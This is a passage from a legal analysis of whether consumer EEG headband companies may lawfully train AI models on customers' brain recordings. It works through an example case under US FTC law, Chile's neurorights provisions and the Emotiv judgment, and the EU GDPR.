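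Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) points out that many products that collect sensitive biometric data now fall outside FDA review. Even if the FDA did review these products, it wouldn't necessarily discover that a company was training a model on customers' recordings, because its review concentrates on whether a device is safe and works.

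### What the FTC has to prove

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It applies regardless of a company's revenue or number of customers, so it covers start-ups too small for Colorado's or California's privacy law. It also applies to foreign companies whose conduct causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, which would include a Canadian company selling headbands to Americans.

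To prove *deception*, the FTC must show that:

- the company made a statement, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead customers;
- customers who were misled were acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect customers' decisions.

It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. *Unfairness* has different elements:

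- the practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

A company that removes names from its data isn't automatically exempt from the Act. The FTC's *Mobile Health Apps Interactive Tool*, a guide for developers, warns that the Act may apply even to health information that isn't identifiable. The company in the example fails Colorado and California's test for de-identified data, and the FTC has long recommended a similar one.

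### A policy with no mention of training

In the headband example, the privacy policy covered producing sleep reports and running the customer's account. The FTC could argue that a reasonable customer would take these to be the only uses of the recordings. On that view, the policy became misleading when the company started training its AI model in spring 2025. Materiality should be fairly easy to show, since many people would want to know that a company was building a commercial AI model from recordings of their sleep.

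The company would reply that it never promised not to train AI. The FTC has distinguished half-truths, which mislead by omission, from complete silence. In *International Harvester* (1984), it treated a tractor maker's silence about a fire hazard as unfair but not deceptive. A policy that lists some uses of data but omits AI training looks more like a half-truth, though the outcome would depend on the wording. A phrase such as "we use your data only to" would make the FTC's case much stronger.

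*Science* found that four companies had no privacy policy. As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the FTC Act doesn't require companies to post one. A company without a policy makes fewer statements that the FTC can call misleading, although its app, packaging and advertising may still create an impression of privacy.

The hardest part of an unfairness case would be showing that the training caused substantial injury. The FTC's guide for developers mentions lost jobs, insurance problems, embarrassment and emotional distress, but only as consequences of exposing health information. Training inside the company exposes no data unless someone steals it or extracts it from the model. The other elements would be easier to prove. Customers couldn't avoid training they didn't know about. The company could point to possible benefits from better sleep tracking or medical research, but the FTC could answer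 that asking for consent would have preserved most of them.

The FTC could argue that losing control over intimate data is itself an injury. In 2024, a federal judge in Idaho allowed a similar argument to proceed against Kochava, a data broker that sold people's precise location data. Because that case involved sales to outsiders, it gives only limited support for a claim about internal AI training.

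### Changing the policy afterwards

The main precedent on amending a privacy policy is the FTC's case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004), the company's policy promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003, it began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's age ranges and gender. On 20 June, it posted a new policy that allowed it to share customers' contact details unless they objected. It didn't alert existing customers and kept renting out the data it had already collected from them until about 1 July.

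The FTC charged Gateway with deception for breaking its original promises and for not notifying customers of the change, which it had also promised to do. The agency also charged that applying the new policy to data Gateway had already collected was unfair. Howard Beales, who headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." FTC officials called the case the agency's first over a material change to a privacy policy.

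The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) required the company to get opt-in consent before applying any material change in its privacy policy to information it already held, and to pay $4,608, its earnings from renting out customers' information. The order bound only Gateway and was due to expire in September 2024. Because Gateway settled without admitting a violation, no court tested the FTC's reasoning. But the agency still applies it, and in its guide for health apps it tells developers to get "affirmative express consent" for new uses of old data.

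Like Gateway, the company in the headband example used the data first and changed its policy later. Under the FTC's approach in Gateway, the old policy would govern the training from spring 2025 to autumn 2026, and the amendment couldn't make that training lawful. If the company then trained another model on the 2024 recordings without asking customers, that would be much like what the FTC called unfair in 2004. It is less clear whether keeping the existing model would count as applying the new policy to old data.

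Gateway's conduct was worse than internal AI training because it broke an explicit promise and gave the information to outsiders. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) identified the injury as unwanted mail and telemarketing calls, and internal AI training causes no comparable injury.

The FTC extended the argument to AI in a blog post on 13 February 2024. It warned that it "may be unfair or deceptive" for a company to start using customers' data for AI training and to tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". FTC staff cited Gateway and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had retroactively widened the range of third parties it could share data with. Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) describes the post as part of a wider effort to oversee AI.

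A blog post doesn't create law, and this one says only that such a change may be illegal. It also concerns companies that back out of privacy commitments, so a headband company would again argue that it had made no relevant commitment. Still, the post shows that the FTC considered AI training a possible violation more than a year before the training in the example began.

### The Health Breach Notification Rule

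The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) requires companies outside HIPAA to notify customers and the FTC after certain breaches of health records. Amendments that took effect on 29 July 2024 made clear that the rule covers most health apps. The rule also applies to foreign companies that hold US residents' data, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC finalizes revised health breach notification rule expanding its scope* (2024).

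The rule covers a "personal health record", which must have the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources. AHIMA (2024), an association of health information professionals, adds that the record must be managed, shared and controlled primarily for the individual. A headband app would probably qualify if it combined EEG with a sleep diary the customer typed in, or if it could sync with another health app. An app that could take data only from the headband would have a stronger case for exemption.

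Morrison Foerster's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand the Health Breach Notification Rule* explains that a breach can be a company's own unauthorised disclosure of data as well as a hack. The FTC's 2023 cases against the prescription discount service GoodRx and the fertility app Premom both involved sharing users' health data with outside companies for purposes such as advertising. If a headband company gave identifiable recordings to a business partner for AI training without customers' permission, it would probably have to notify those customers.

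It is less clear that internal training counts as a breach. A breach requires someone to *acquire* the information without the customer's authorisation, and the headband company already had the recordings. The FTC could argue that the company acquired them again when it copied them into a training set for a purpose the customer hadn't authorised. The agency left room for that argument by not defining "authorization", which AHIMA says it wants to judge on the facts. Faegre Drinker (2024) also quotes the FTC as saying that a breach is "not limited to cybersecurity intrusions or nefarious behavior". The company's reading of "acquisition" is more natural, but it could still lose.

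The question matters because the FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation of this rule. It generally can't do so for a first violation of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, removed its usual way of getting money back for consumers.

### Model deletion orders

The FTC first ordered the deletion of algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. Three later cases are closer to the headband example:

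- **Everalbum (2021).** Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. It led users to believe that it wouldn't apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. The company also extracted millions of faces from users' photos and used them to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. Under the settlement, it had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.
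- **WW and Kurbo (2022).** WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they collected children's personal information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, in violation of the federal children's privacy law. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models or algorithms derived from that information.
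- **Ring (2023).** Ring, Amazon's home security company, gave employees and contractors wide access to customers' videos and used some of the videos to train algorithms. It relied on general wording about product improvement in its terms of service. It agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

The FTC imposed similar terms on the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. In these orders, the agency treated a trained model as something a company can gain unlawfully, as Gateway gained its $4,608. Losing its model could cost a small headband company far more than a typical fine.

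Everalbum is the closest match. In both cases, customers gave the company sensitive data for an ordinary service, and the company used it to build a general-purpose model with commercial value. The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' data. Similar wording in an EEG case would cover later versions of a brain foundation model that started from the old weights, even if the company had trained them on new recordings.

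But the FTC charged Everalbum with making specific false statements and with failing to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. It didn't charge the undisclosed training as a violation in itself. A headband company that had said nothing about AI could argue that Everalbum was about broken promises.

The Kurbo case depended on a statute that requires parental consent to collect data from children under 13. It would be a strong precedent against a company that collected children's EEG without that consent, but no equivalent federal statute protects adults. The Ring case is useful against companies that rely on vague language about improving their products, though the FTC's main concern there was that workers could watch people in their bedrooms and bathrooms. Software that processes brainwave recordings with no names attached is less obviously intrusive.

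It is also uncertain whether the FTC could impose model deletion on a company that fought the case. Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint against it, and the later companies all settled. A headband company could object that deletion was excessive, as it could in Colorado, but the FTC would have a good reply if the company could retrain the model on recordings from customers who agreed.

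Only the FTC can enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, so customers can't sue under it if the agency does nothing. Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC's case-by-case approach also limits its power to regulate neurotechnology.

### The senators' letter and the MIND Act

Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey asked the FTC to investigate brain data before the *Science* report appeared. They wrote to its chair, Andrew Ferguson, on 28 April 2025, according to Cooley's *Senators Urge FTC Action on Consumer Neural Data, Signaling Heightened Scrutiny* (2025). Muse announced its foundation model about five weeks after the letter.

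The letter, which Senate Democrats published, cited the Neurorights Foundation's survey of consumer neurotechnology companies. It argued that someone who uses a brain device for medical or cognitive support "should not later learn their brain signals trained an AI system". The senators asked the FTC to:

- investigate whether neurotechnology companies were breaking Section 5;
- use its power to demand information from companies about how they handle and share neural data;
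- clarify how its existing privacy standards apply to neural data;
- enforce the children's privacy law;
- begin writing rules that would limit secondary uses such as AI training;
- apply basic disclosure standards to all neurotechnology, even when companies de-identify the data.

The request for information could have been especially useful, because the FTC can require companies to answer questions without first accusing them of breaking the law. The companies' answers might have revealed undisclosed training before journalists did. The senators asked for a reply within 30 days, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data* (2025) says they received none.

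In September 2025, the same senators introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (MIND Act). It would give the FTC a year to study neural data and report to Congress on gaps in existing law, and would authorise $10 million for the work. The study would also cover related data that could reveal a person's mental state, such as sleep patterns and eye movements.

The report would have to include recommendations on consent and restrictions on use. One option the bill lists is "separate, conspicuous consent" for using neural data to develop or deploy "computational models of the brain". The bill doesn't define that phrase, but it could reasonably be read to include a brain foundation model. The FTC would also have to consider what happens to neural data when a company is sold or goes bankrupt. Many policies allow brain data to pass to a new owner.

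Under the bill, headband companies would have no new duties until Congress passed another law or the FTC acted under its existing powers. The bill's only binding restrictions apply to federal agencies, which would have to follow new government guidance when buying or using neurotechnology. The committee's announcement that the bill would establish a "federal standard" therefore overstates its effect.

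The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in 2026 that it had not advanced and was unlikely to do so in an election year. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Federal challenges to state AI laws

Federal law could also weaken the state protections through *pre-emption*, in which a federal rule overrides a state one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered burdensome, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and called for legislation to override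 them.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the neural data laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. They are also not obvious targets of the order, because Colorado's and Connecticut's consent rules and California's right to limit apply to sensitive data whether or not a company uses AI, as Washington's law does to health data. The order criticised a different Colorado law, on discrimination by AI systems, which the state has since replaced.

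State rules that specifically mention AI are more vulnerable to legal challenge or federal preemption. The order asked the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information. A company might object on that ground to Connecticut's required statement about training large language models or to Vermont's forthcoming disclosure rule. A federal law that overrode state regulation of AI systems could also override California's ban on AI-based brain monitoring at work.

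The effect of a federal law limiting state AI regulation would depend on its exceptions. The House version of the 2025 moratorium exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as comparable technology, so the main state neural data rules would have had a good chance of surviving. A general federal privacy law could threaten them more, because it might replace state rules on sensitive data even if it never mentioned AI.

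## Chile's constitutional protection and the Emotiv judgment

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Less than two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, one of the companies in the *Science* investigation, to delete a customer's brain recordings. The case is the closest precedent for the headband example because Emotiv kept consumers' EEG for research. But the order helped only that customer. A stronger data protection law would help the others, but Congress has voted to delay it until October 2027.

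### What the constitution says

The amendment, Law 21.383, added a paragraph to the part of the constitution that protects life and physical and psychological integrity. The paragraph requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their integrity, and directs Congress to regulate the use of such technology on people, with special protection for "brain activity, as well as the information coming from it". An EEG recording is information of this kind, whether or not a company uses it to identify anyone.

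The amendment doesn't define valid consent, specify which companies have duties or set penalties for violations. It leaves these matters to ordinary legislation, which Congress can write in more detail and change more easily as devices develop. The same group of politicians had proposed a separate neurorights bill to supply the detail, but Congress has not finished work on it. Courts have therefore had to look for rules in older statutes.

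Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák criticised the amendment in an editorial for a Chilean law journal.

### Girardi's complaint

*Law No. 21.383* (2021), published in Chile's Official Journal, lists Guido Girardi first among the five senators who proposed the amendment. In March 2022, shortly after leaving the Senate, he received an Insight, a wireless EEG headset he had bought on Emotiv's website.

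According to the judgment of Chile's Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023), the plaintiff opened an account on Emotiv's cloud service and then installed the company's software, accepting the terms both times. Because he had chosen the free licence over the paid "PRO" version, he couldn't export his brain data. He recorded some anyway, and then learned that Emotiv had stored all of it in its cloud.

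Girardi brought a *protection action*, a fast procedure for people who believe an unlawful or arbitrary act has violated or threatened their constitutional rights. He argued that Emotiv had exposed him to risks including hacking, re-identification, the sale of his brain data and its reuse without his permission. He also objected that the company kept users' brain data for "scientific and historical research" even after they closed their accounts.

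### Emotiv's defence

Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented to the processing of his personal and brain data. It said he could have withdrawn this consent or asked Emotiv to delete the data, but had done neither and hadn't answered its emails. It described the risks he listed as hypothetical and common to any online service that handles personal data.

Emotiv argued that the recordings it used for research were completely anonymised, encrypted and stored apart from users' personal details. Chile's data protection statute, Law 19.628, defines "statistical data" as data that nobody can associate with an identified or identifiable person. Emotiv said the research data met this definition and so fell outside the statute. Interaxon could make a similar argument about the recordings from which it removed names and email addresses.

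Emotiv also told the court that it followed EU data protection law and pseudonymised users' data. That doesn't support its argument about research, because pseudonymised data isn't anonymous.

The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected Girardi's action on 24 May 2023. The court had asked the authorities whether the Insight needed approval. The Public Health Institute and the health ministry both said it didn't. The customs service said the device needed a certificate required for importing certain goods, and that customs could find no such certificate.

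### The Supreme Court's reasoning

On 9 August 2023, the Supreme Court reversed the decision and deleted most of the lower court's reasoning. It described the 2021 amendment as a "direct mandate of protection", but took its rule on consent from Law 20.120, a 2006 statute on scientific research involving human beings.

Under Law 20.120, research on a person requires their prior, express, free and informed consent. The person must know the essential aspects of the research, such as its purpose and risks, and that they can refuse or withdraw without penalty. Researchers must ask for consent again if the terms of the research change, unless an ethics committee considers the change minor.

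The court held that Emotiv, in its argument about anonymised data, had skipped the earlier question of whether users had agreed to the research at all. A company that collects information for one purpose can't use it for another without the person's knowledge and approval. The court also refused to infer that approval from the terms a customer accepts when buying a device, and required specific consent that states the purpose of the research.

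This reasoning fits the headband example closely, since the customer never agreed to AI training. Under the court's approach, removing names and email addresses doesn't make up for the missing consent. In Colorado and California, by contrast, data that passes the states' de-identification tests falls outside their privacy laws.

In the second part of the judgment, the court reasoned that the authorities should examine consumer devices like the Insight before companies sell them in Chile, because brain activity had once been a private matter, measured only in medical settings. It found that Emotiv had violated the rights to integrity and privacy by selling the headset without all the relevant authorisations and without a health evaluation.

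Girardi got only part of what he had asked for.

| Girardi's request | The court's decision |
|---|---|
| Change the privacy policy for users in Chile | No direct order |
| Stop selling the Insight in Chile until the policy changes | No ban; the health and customs authorities must assess the device and take any lawful action needed |
| Delete his brain data immediately | Granted, for all information stored in Emotiv's cloud or portals from his use of the device |

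### What the judgment left open

Chilean judgments generally bind only the parties to the case, so Emotiv didn't have to delete anyone else's recordings. Later courts may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. Another customer would need to file their own action, normally within 30 days of the act they object to or of learning about it. Someone who first heard about AI training from press coverage in November 2026 would have until some time in December to file.

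The order also doesn't mention AI models. It covers information that Emotiv had "stored" in its cloud or portals, which most naturally means recordings and the results calculated from them. Girardi could argue that a model trained on his EEG also stores information about his use of the headset. He would have to explain how, though, and there is only weak evidence that brain foundation models retain individual recordings. The court had no reason to consider the question, because nobody had told it that Emotiv was training a model.

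The court also did not decide whether Emotiv's research data was anonymous. Emotiv could delete Girardi's recordings only if it could find them among everyone else's, which would mean they weren't anonymous. The court ordered the deletion of all the information without addressing this problem.

The form of consent is also uncertain. The Corte Suprema de Chile quoted a provision of Law 20.120 that requires a written record signed by the participant, the person responsible for the research and the director of the institution where it takes place. A company selling EEG headbands would find it very hard to get all three signatures for each of thousands of online customers. The court didn't explain whether a separate tick-box describing the research would be enough.

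The data-sharing offer that Emotiv described in 2025 comes closer to what the court required than general terms of use do. It would probably still fall short if it didn't tell customers that the company wanted the data to build a commercial AI model.

### Criticism of the reasoning

Chilean scholars have given the judgment a mixed reception. Garcés Ramírez concludes in *Protección de datos neuronales* that the judgment's innovations and omissions have provoked criticism and doubts. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri criticize the judgment, the constitutional amendment and the neurorights bill in *Neuroderechos en Chile*.

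The court's use of Law 20.120 is one weak point in the judgment. That statute was written for research on human beings, with ethics committees and research directors, and the court didn't explain why it also covers a company analysing recordings customers have already made. The company in the headband example could argue that it was developing a product, not conducting scientific research. But that argument would make it harder to defend the training as research for the public good. The customer could also still rely on the court's broader statement that companies can't reuse information without the person's knowledge and approval.

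It is also unclear how much the outcome depended on consent. The court said Emotiv had violated the constitution by selling the headset without authorisations and a health evaluation. It did not find that Emotiv had used Girardi's own recordings in research. A later court could therefore treat the passage on research consent as secondary, which would make the case a weaker precedent on AI training than it first appears.

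Bravo Alliende (2024), in *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas*, uses the case to discuss how far judges should defer to expert agencies. The two health authorities had said that the Insight needed no approval, and the only document known to be missing was the customs certificate. The Supreme Court nevertheless criticised the lack of a health evaluation and sent the device back to the Public Health Institute. The court didn't identify a rule requiring Emotiv to get health approval before selling the headset, though this may have been a sensible precaution with a new technology.

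Cornejo-Plaza et al. (2024) are more sympathetic to special protection, arguing that ordinary data protection law, including Chile's outdated statute, does not adequately protect neural data.

### The delayed data protection law

Chile's data protection statute dates from 1999. A 2018 amendment made data protection a constitutional right, but the country still had no data protection regulator. Baker McKenzie's *Chile reform of the data protection act* gives this as a reason for the statute's weak enforcement. *Ley Núm. 21.719*, published in the Diario Oficial on 13 December 2024, rewrites most of the old statute along EU lines and creates a Personal Data Protection Agency. The new law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026.

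In May 2026, the Senate rejected the nominees for the agency's governing council, according to a timeline from Austria's trade promotion organisation, Advantage Austria's *Ley 21.719 Proteccion de Datos Personales* (2026). The government then missed the 1 June deadline for setting up the agency. Marusic (2026) reports in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* that associations of large companies then called for a delay, arguing that without the agency they couldn't be certain what the law required.

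A bill to postpone Chile's new data protection law by a year entered Congress on 1 September, according to the law firm alert *Novedades Nueva Ley Protección de Datos Personales* (Flisfisch and Vilches, 2026). The Senate shortened the delay, moving the date from the government's proposal of December to 15 October 2027. It also enlarged the agency's council from three members to five and passed the bill by 33 votes to 6, according to *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (CNN Chile, 2026).

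In mid-November, the Chamber of Deputies approved a bill to postpone Law 21.719, leaving the bill ready to become law, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). Law 21.719 therefore almost certainly did not take effect on 1 December. 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reported that the agency still had not been set up when Congress approved the delay.

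The postponement mainly affects enforcement and foreign companies' duties. In October, the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) explained that the bill wasn't meant to change the law's substantive obligations.

### What the new law requires

Law 21.719 will apply to a company outside Chile if it offers goods or services to people in the country or monitors their behaviour. The law sets no minimum for customers or revenue, so it will cover small headband makers that Colorado's and California's laws exclude.

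The law's list of sensitive data includes health data, biometric data and data on a person's "human biological profile", but not neural data. An EEG recording made to assess someone's sleep probably qualifies as health data or as part of a biological profile. The constitution requires legislators to give special protection to information from the brain, and a Chilean court would probably read an ambiguous category with that in mind. That would give the customer a good answer if a company objected that an ordinary night's sleep reveals no illness and that the law's examples of biological profiles are genetic, proteomic and metabolic data.

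Processing sensitive data generally requires explicit consent. The consent must be informed, given in advance and specific to a purpose, and the person can withdraw it at any time. If a company asks for consent as part of a contract that can be carried out without the data, the law presumes the person didn't give it freely. This would make it risky for a headband company to put consent to AI training in the terms customers must accept to use the device.

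There are exceptions for some scientific research in the public interest. A hospital studying epilepsy could use them more easily than a company building a proprietary model for its business partners.

The agency will be able to issue rules, investigate companies and impose fines, which the law sets in *monthly tax units* (UTM), an amount that Chile adjusts for inflation. ANCI's *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), a leaflet from the national cybersecurity agency, gives the maximum as 20,000 UTM. At the rates shown by BioBioChile's *Ley de Protección de Datos vuelve a aplazar su entrada en vigencia* (2026), the three levels are:

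- up to 5,000 UTM, or about $360,000, for minor violations;
- up to 10,000 UTM, or about $720,000, for serious ones, such as processing data without a legal basis;
- up to 20,000 UTM, or about $1.45 million, for very serious ones, such as knowingly processing sensitive data unlawfully.

Repeat offenders face higher fines, which for larger companies can reach 4% of annual revenue. The postponement bill, as introduced, proposed written warnings during the law's first year, so a company might not face an immediate fine even for training after October 2027.

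### The headband example in Chile

All the training in the example took place under the old statute, which remains in force until the new law begins. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Chile*, the old statute allows companies to process personal data only if a law permits it or the person has given informed, written consent. The company had no consent for AI training. It might rely on an exception for internal processing for statistical and similar purposes, but the statute has a separate, stricter rule for sensitive data, which includes information about physical or mental health. The statute also generally limits companies to using data for the purposes they collected it for.

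The old statute doesn't state clearly whether it applies to foreign companies. The Emotiv case suggests that this isn't a serious obstacle to a protection action, since the Supreme Court gave orders to a company based in San Francisco. Enforcing such orders may be harder if the company has no staff or property in Chile.

The customer's best option would be a protection action that relied on the Emotiv judgment. If it succeeded, a court could order the company to delete the customer's recordings, including the copies in the training set. It might also order the company to stop using them in new versions of the model. Ordering the company to delete the existing model would go well beyond what the Supreme Court ordered in 2023, and the company could object that one person's complaint in Chile would then affect customers in every country.

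A customer can also bring a claim under the old statute, but the usual fine is at most 10 UTM (roughly $720). To get compensation as well, the customer would have to prove that the training harmed them. The national consumer agency, SERNAC, can bring collective cases over consumers' personal data, which might be a more realistic threat to a company with many Chilean customers.

From 15 October 2027, the company would need explicit consent to train another model on the 2024 recordings. Its amended policy wouldn't be enough unless customers had actively agreed to that specific use. The company would still need consent if it removed names and email addresses. The new law defines anonymisation as an irreversible process that destroys every link between the data and the person, and the company could still match its training copies to the originals in the customer's account.

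The new law is less clear about the model the company has already trained. Customers can demand deletion of personal data a company has processed unlawfully, but they would first have to show that the model contains their data. The law doesn't specifically provide for model deletion. It allows the agency to suspend a company's data processing for up to 30 days after repeated very serious violations, which would interrupt training but leave the existing model unchanged.

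### The neurorights bill

The companion bill would fill some of these gaps by regulating neurotechnology directly. The version introduced in October 2020 would have made neural data a special category of sensitive health data and applied Chile's organ donation law, where relevant, to its collection and use, as if a brain recording were a part of the body. This would make it hard for a company to treat recordings as an ordinary business asset, but organ donation rules give little guidance on data that a company can copy, combine with other people's recordings and use to train a model.

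The Senate passed a revised version in December 2021 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Belisario and colleagues describe the bill as pending, and it does not appear to have become law since. Five years after the amendment, Chile still lacks the legislation on brain activity that its constitution calls for.

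## European Union data protection and health rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers almost all information about identifiable people. It does not mention neural data. An EEG recording gets extra protection only if it counts as health data or biometric data, and a headband company would argue that a recording of an ordinary night's sleep is neither. That argument is weaker in the EU than in Colorado because the EU's Court of Justice interprets the protected categories broadly. The company in the headband example had to tell the customer about the training beforehand in any case, and if the recording counts as health or biometric data, it almost certainly also needed the customer's explicit consent to train its model.

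The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A Canadian company that markets headbands to French customers is offering them goods, and recording their sleep every night probably counts as monitoring. The GDPR applies regardless of a company's revenue or number of customers, and it was in force throughout the training.

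### When a recording is personal data

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a regulator considers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. A recording in a customer's account clearly qualifies as personal data, so the dispute is about copies used for training without the customer's name.

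In June 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published *TechDispatch on Neurodata*. The report concludes that human neurodata is personal data because brain signals are unique to each person. The AEPD's *Neurodata* makes a similar point by comparing brain data to genetic data, which the GDPR does protect by name. The report's conclusion goes further than the experiments on EEG identification support, and courts don't have to follow it because the report is guidance.

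The Court of Justice took a more flexible view in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the list linking codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS agreed, but a lower EU court annulled its decision.

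The Court of Justice overturned that ruling. Two of its conclusions matter for headbands:

- Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. If a recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, the data may be anonymous in that recipient's hands.
- Whether an organisation must tell people who will receive their data depends on whether it can identify them when it collects the data. The SRB could, so it had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone.

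The case involved a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its definition of personal data is the same as the GDPR's.

The company in the headband example can match the training copies to the originals in customers' accounts, so it still holds the copies as personal data. A business partner that received only the copies might hold anonymous data, unless the timestamps or the signal gave it a realistic way to identify people. The company would still have to tell customers about the partner. Emotiv told the Chilean courts that it pseudonymised users' data and also that its research data was anonymous. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the same recordings can be both pseudonymised and anonymous, but usually only for different holders.

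### Why a sleep score may be health data

The GDPR defines health data as personal data about physical or mental health that reveals information about a person's "health status". Its preamble says this includes information about a person's physiological state, whatever the source. Marketing an EEG headband for wellness may keep it outside the medical device rules, but its recordings are still health data if they reveal information about the wearer's health status.

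Suppose the app gives a customer a sleep score of 54 out of 100 because they woke eleven times and had little deep sleep. The score describes how well a bodily function is working, and a run of low scores might suggest insomnia. In 2015, the EU's national data protection authorities advised that raw sensor data counts as health data if someone can use it, alone or with other data, to draw conclusions about a person's health or health risks. They added that such conclusions are health data even when they are wrong. They did not consider a step count from a single walk to be health data if the app couldn't combine it with other data about the user. A year of EEG recordings is much closer to the sensor data they counted as health data than to that step count.

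The Court of Justice has also interpreted the category broadly. In 2024, it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even if the buyer needed no prescription and might have been buying for someone else. In a 2023 case against Meta, it held that the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data apply whether or not the company intends to learn anything sensitive. This undermines the argument, which might work in California, that a company can avoid restrictions on sensitive data by training on it without drawing inferences.

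The company could reply that a normal score reveals nothing about health, and that the category would have no limits if every bodily measurement counted. This argument is reasonable for one night's score but weak for a year of recordings. The Meta judgment also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the restrictions cover the whole set. A few nights containing epileptic discharges could therefore bring a customer's other recordings under the restrictions. No court appears to have decided the question for sleep EEG.

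The GDPR's rules on biometric data are less likely to protect neural data. The EDPS notes that neurodata often falls into the health or biometric category. The GDPR defines biometric data as data from technical processing of a person's characteristics that allows unique identification, but gives it extra protection only when a company uses it to uniquely identify someone. That protection wouldn't cover training a model on sleep recordings, and neither would Colorado's law on the narrow reading.

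The GDPR applies to a headband company as well as to a hospital, but some advice to consumers understates this protection. *Mind Your Mind* (Lyreskog, Chneiweiss and colleagues, 2026) states that wellness devices often operate outside the rules for clinical records and lists the GDPR among those rules, which is correct for HIPAA in the United States but not for the GDPR. It gives sounder practical advice when it warns customers about policies that mention "algorithm training" or improving services without asking for separate consent.

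### The legal basis for training

A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Three are relevant here: consent, a contract with the customer and the company's *legitimate interests*. The company in the example never asked for consent to train a model. Its contract covers only the data use needed to provide the service, and the company can produce sleep reports without a general-purpose brain foundation model.

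That leaves legitimate interests, which the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) examines in detail. The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the national data protection authorities. It adopted the opinion at the request of the Irish authority. A company relying on legitimate interests must show that:

- its interest is lawful, precisely stated and real;
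- it needs the data to pursue that interest and has no less intrusive way to do so;
- the interests and rights of the people concerned don't override its own.

Building a better model of sleep is a lawful interest. Necessity is harder to prove, because the company could have asked for volunteers or tested whether fewer recordings were enough. The last condition depends partly on what customers reasonably expected, given their relationship with the company and what it had told them. As in Colorado, customers would probably not have expected the training.

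The EDPB lists replacing names and email addresses with fake ones as a possible safeguard. It considers this most suitable when the content of the data doesn't matter to the training. A model trained on EEG learns from the content, so the safeguard leaves most of the sensitive information in place. The opinion also suggests letting people opt out before training starts, which the company in the example didn't do.

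### Explicit consent

If the recordings are health data, the GDPR prohibits processing them unless the company has a legal basis and one of a list of exceptions also applies. Neither a contract nor a company's legitimate interests is on that list. For a consumer headband, the usual exception is *explicit consent*, which means a clear statement agreeing to a specific use.

The company would normally need explicit consent even for the sleep reports. A well-designed app would ask for it separately from the general terms, then ask again before using the recordings for AI training. Accepting the policy in the example wasn't explicit consent to training.

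Most of the other exceptions don't fit a company that keeps recordings in private accounts and analyses them for its own product development. One covers data that people have clearly chosen to make public, and another covers medical care by professionals with a duty of confidentiality.

### A new purpose, or scientific research

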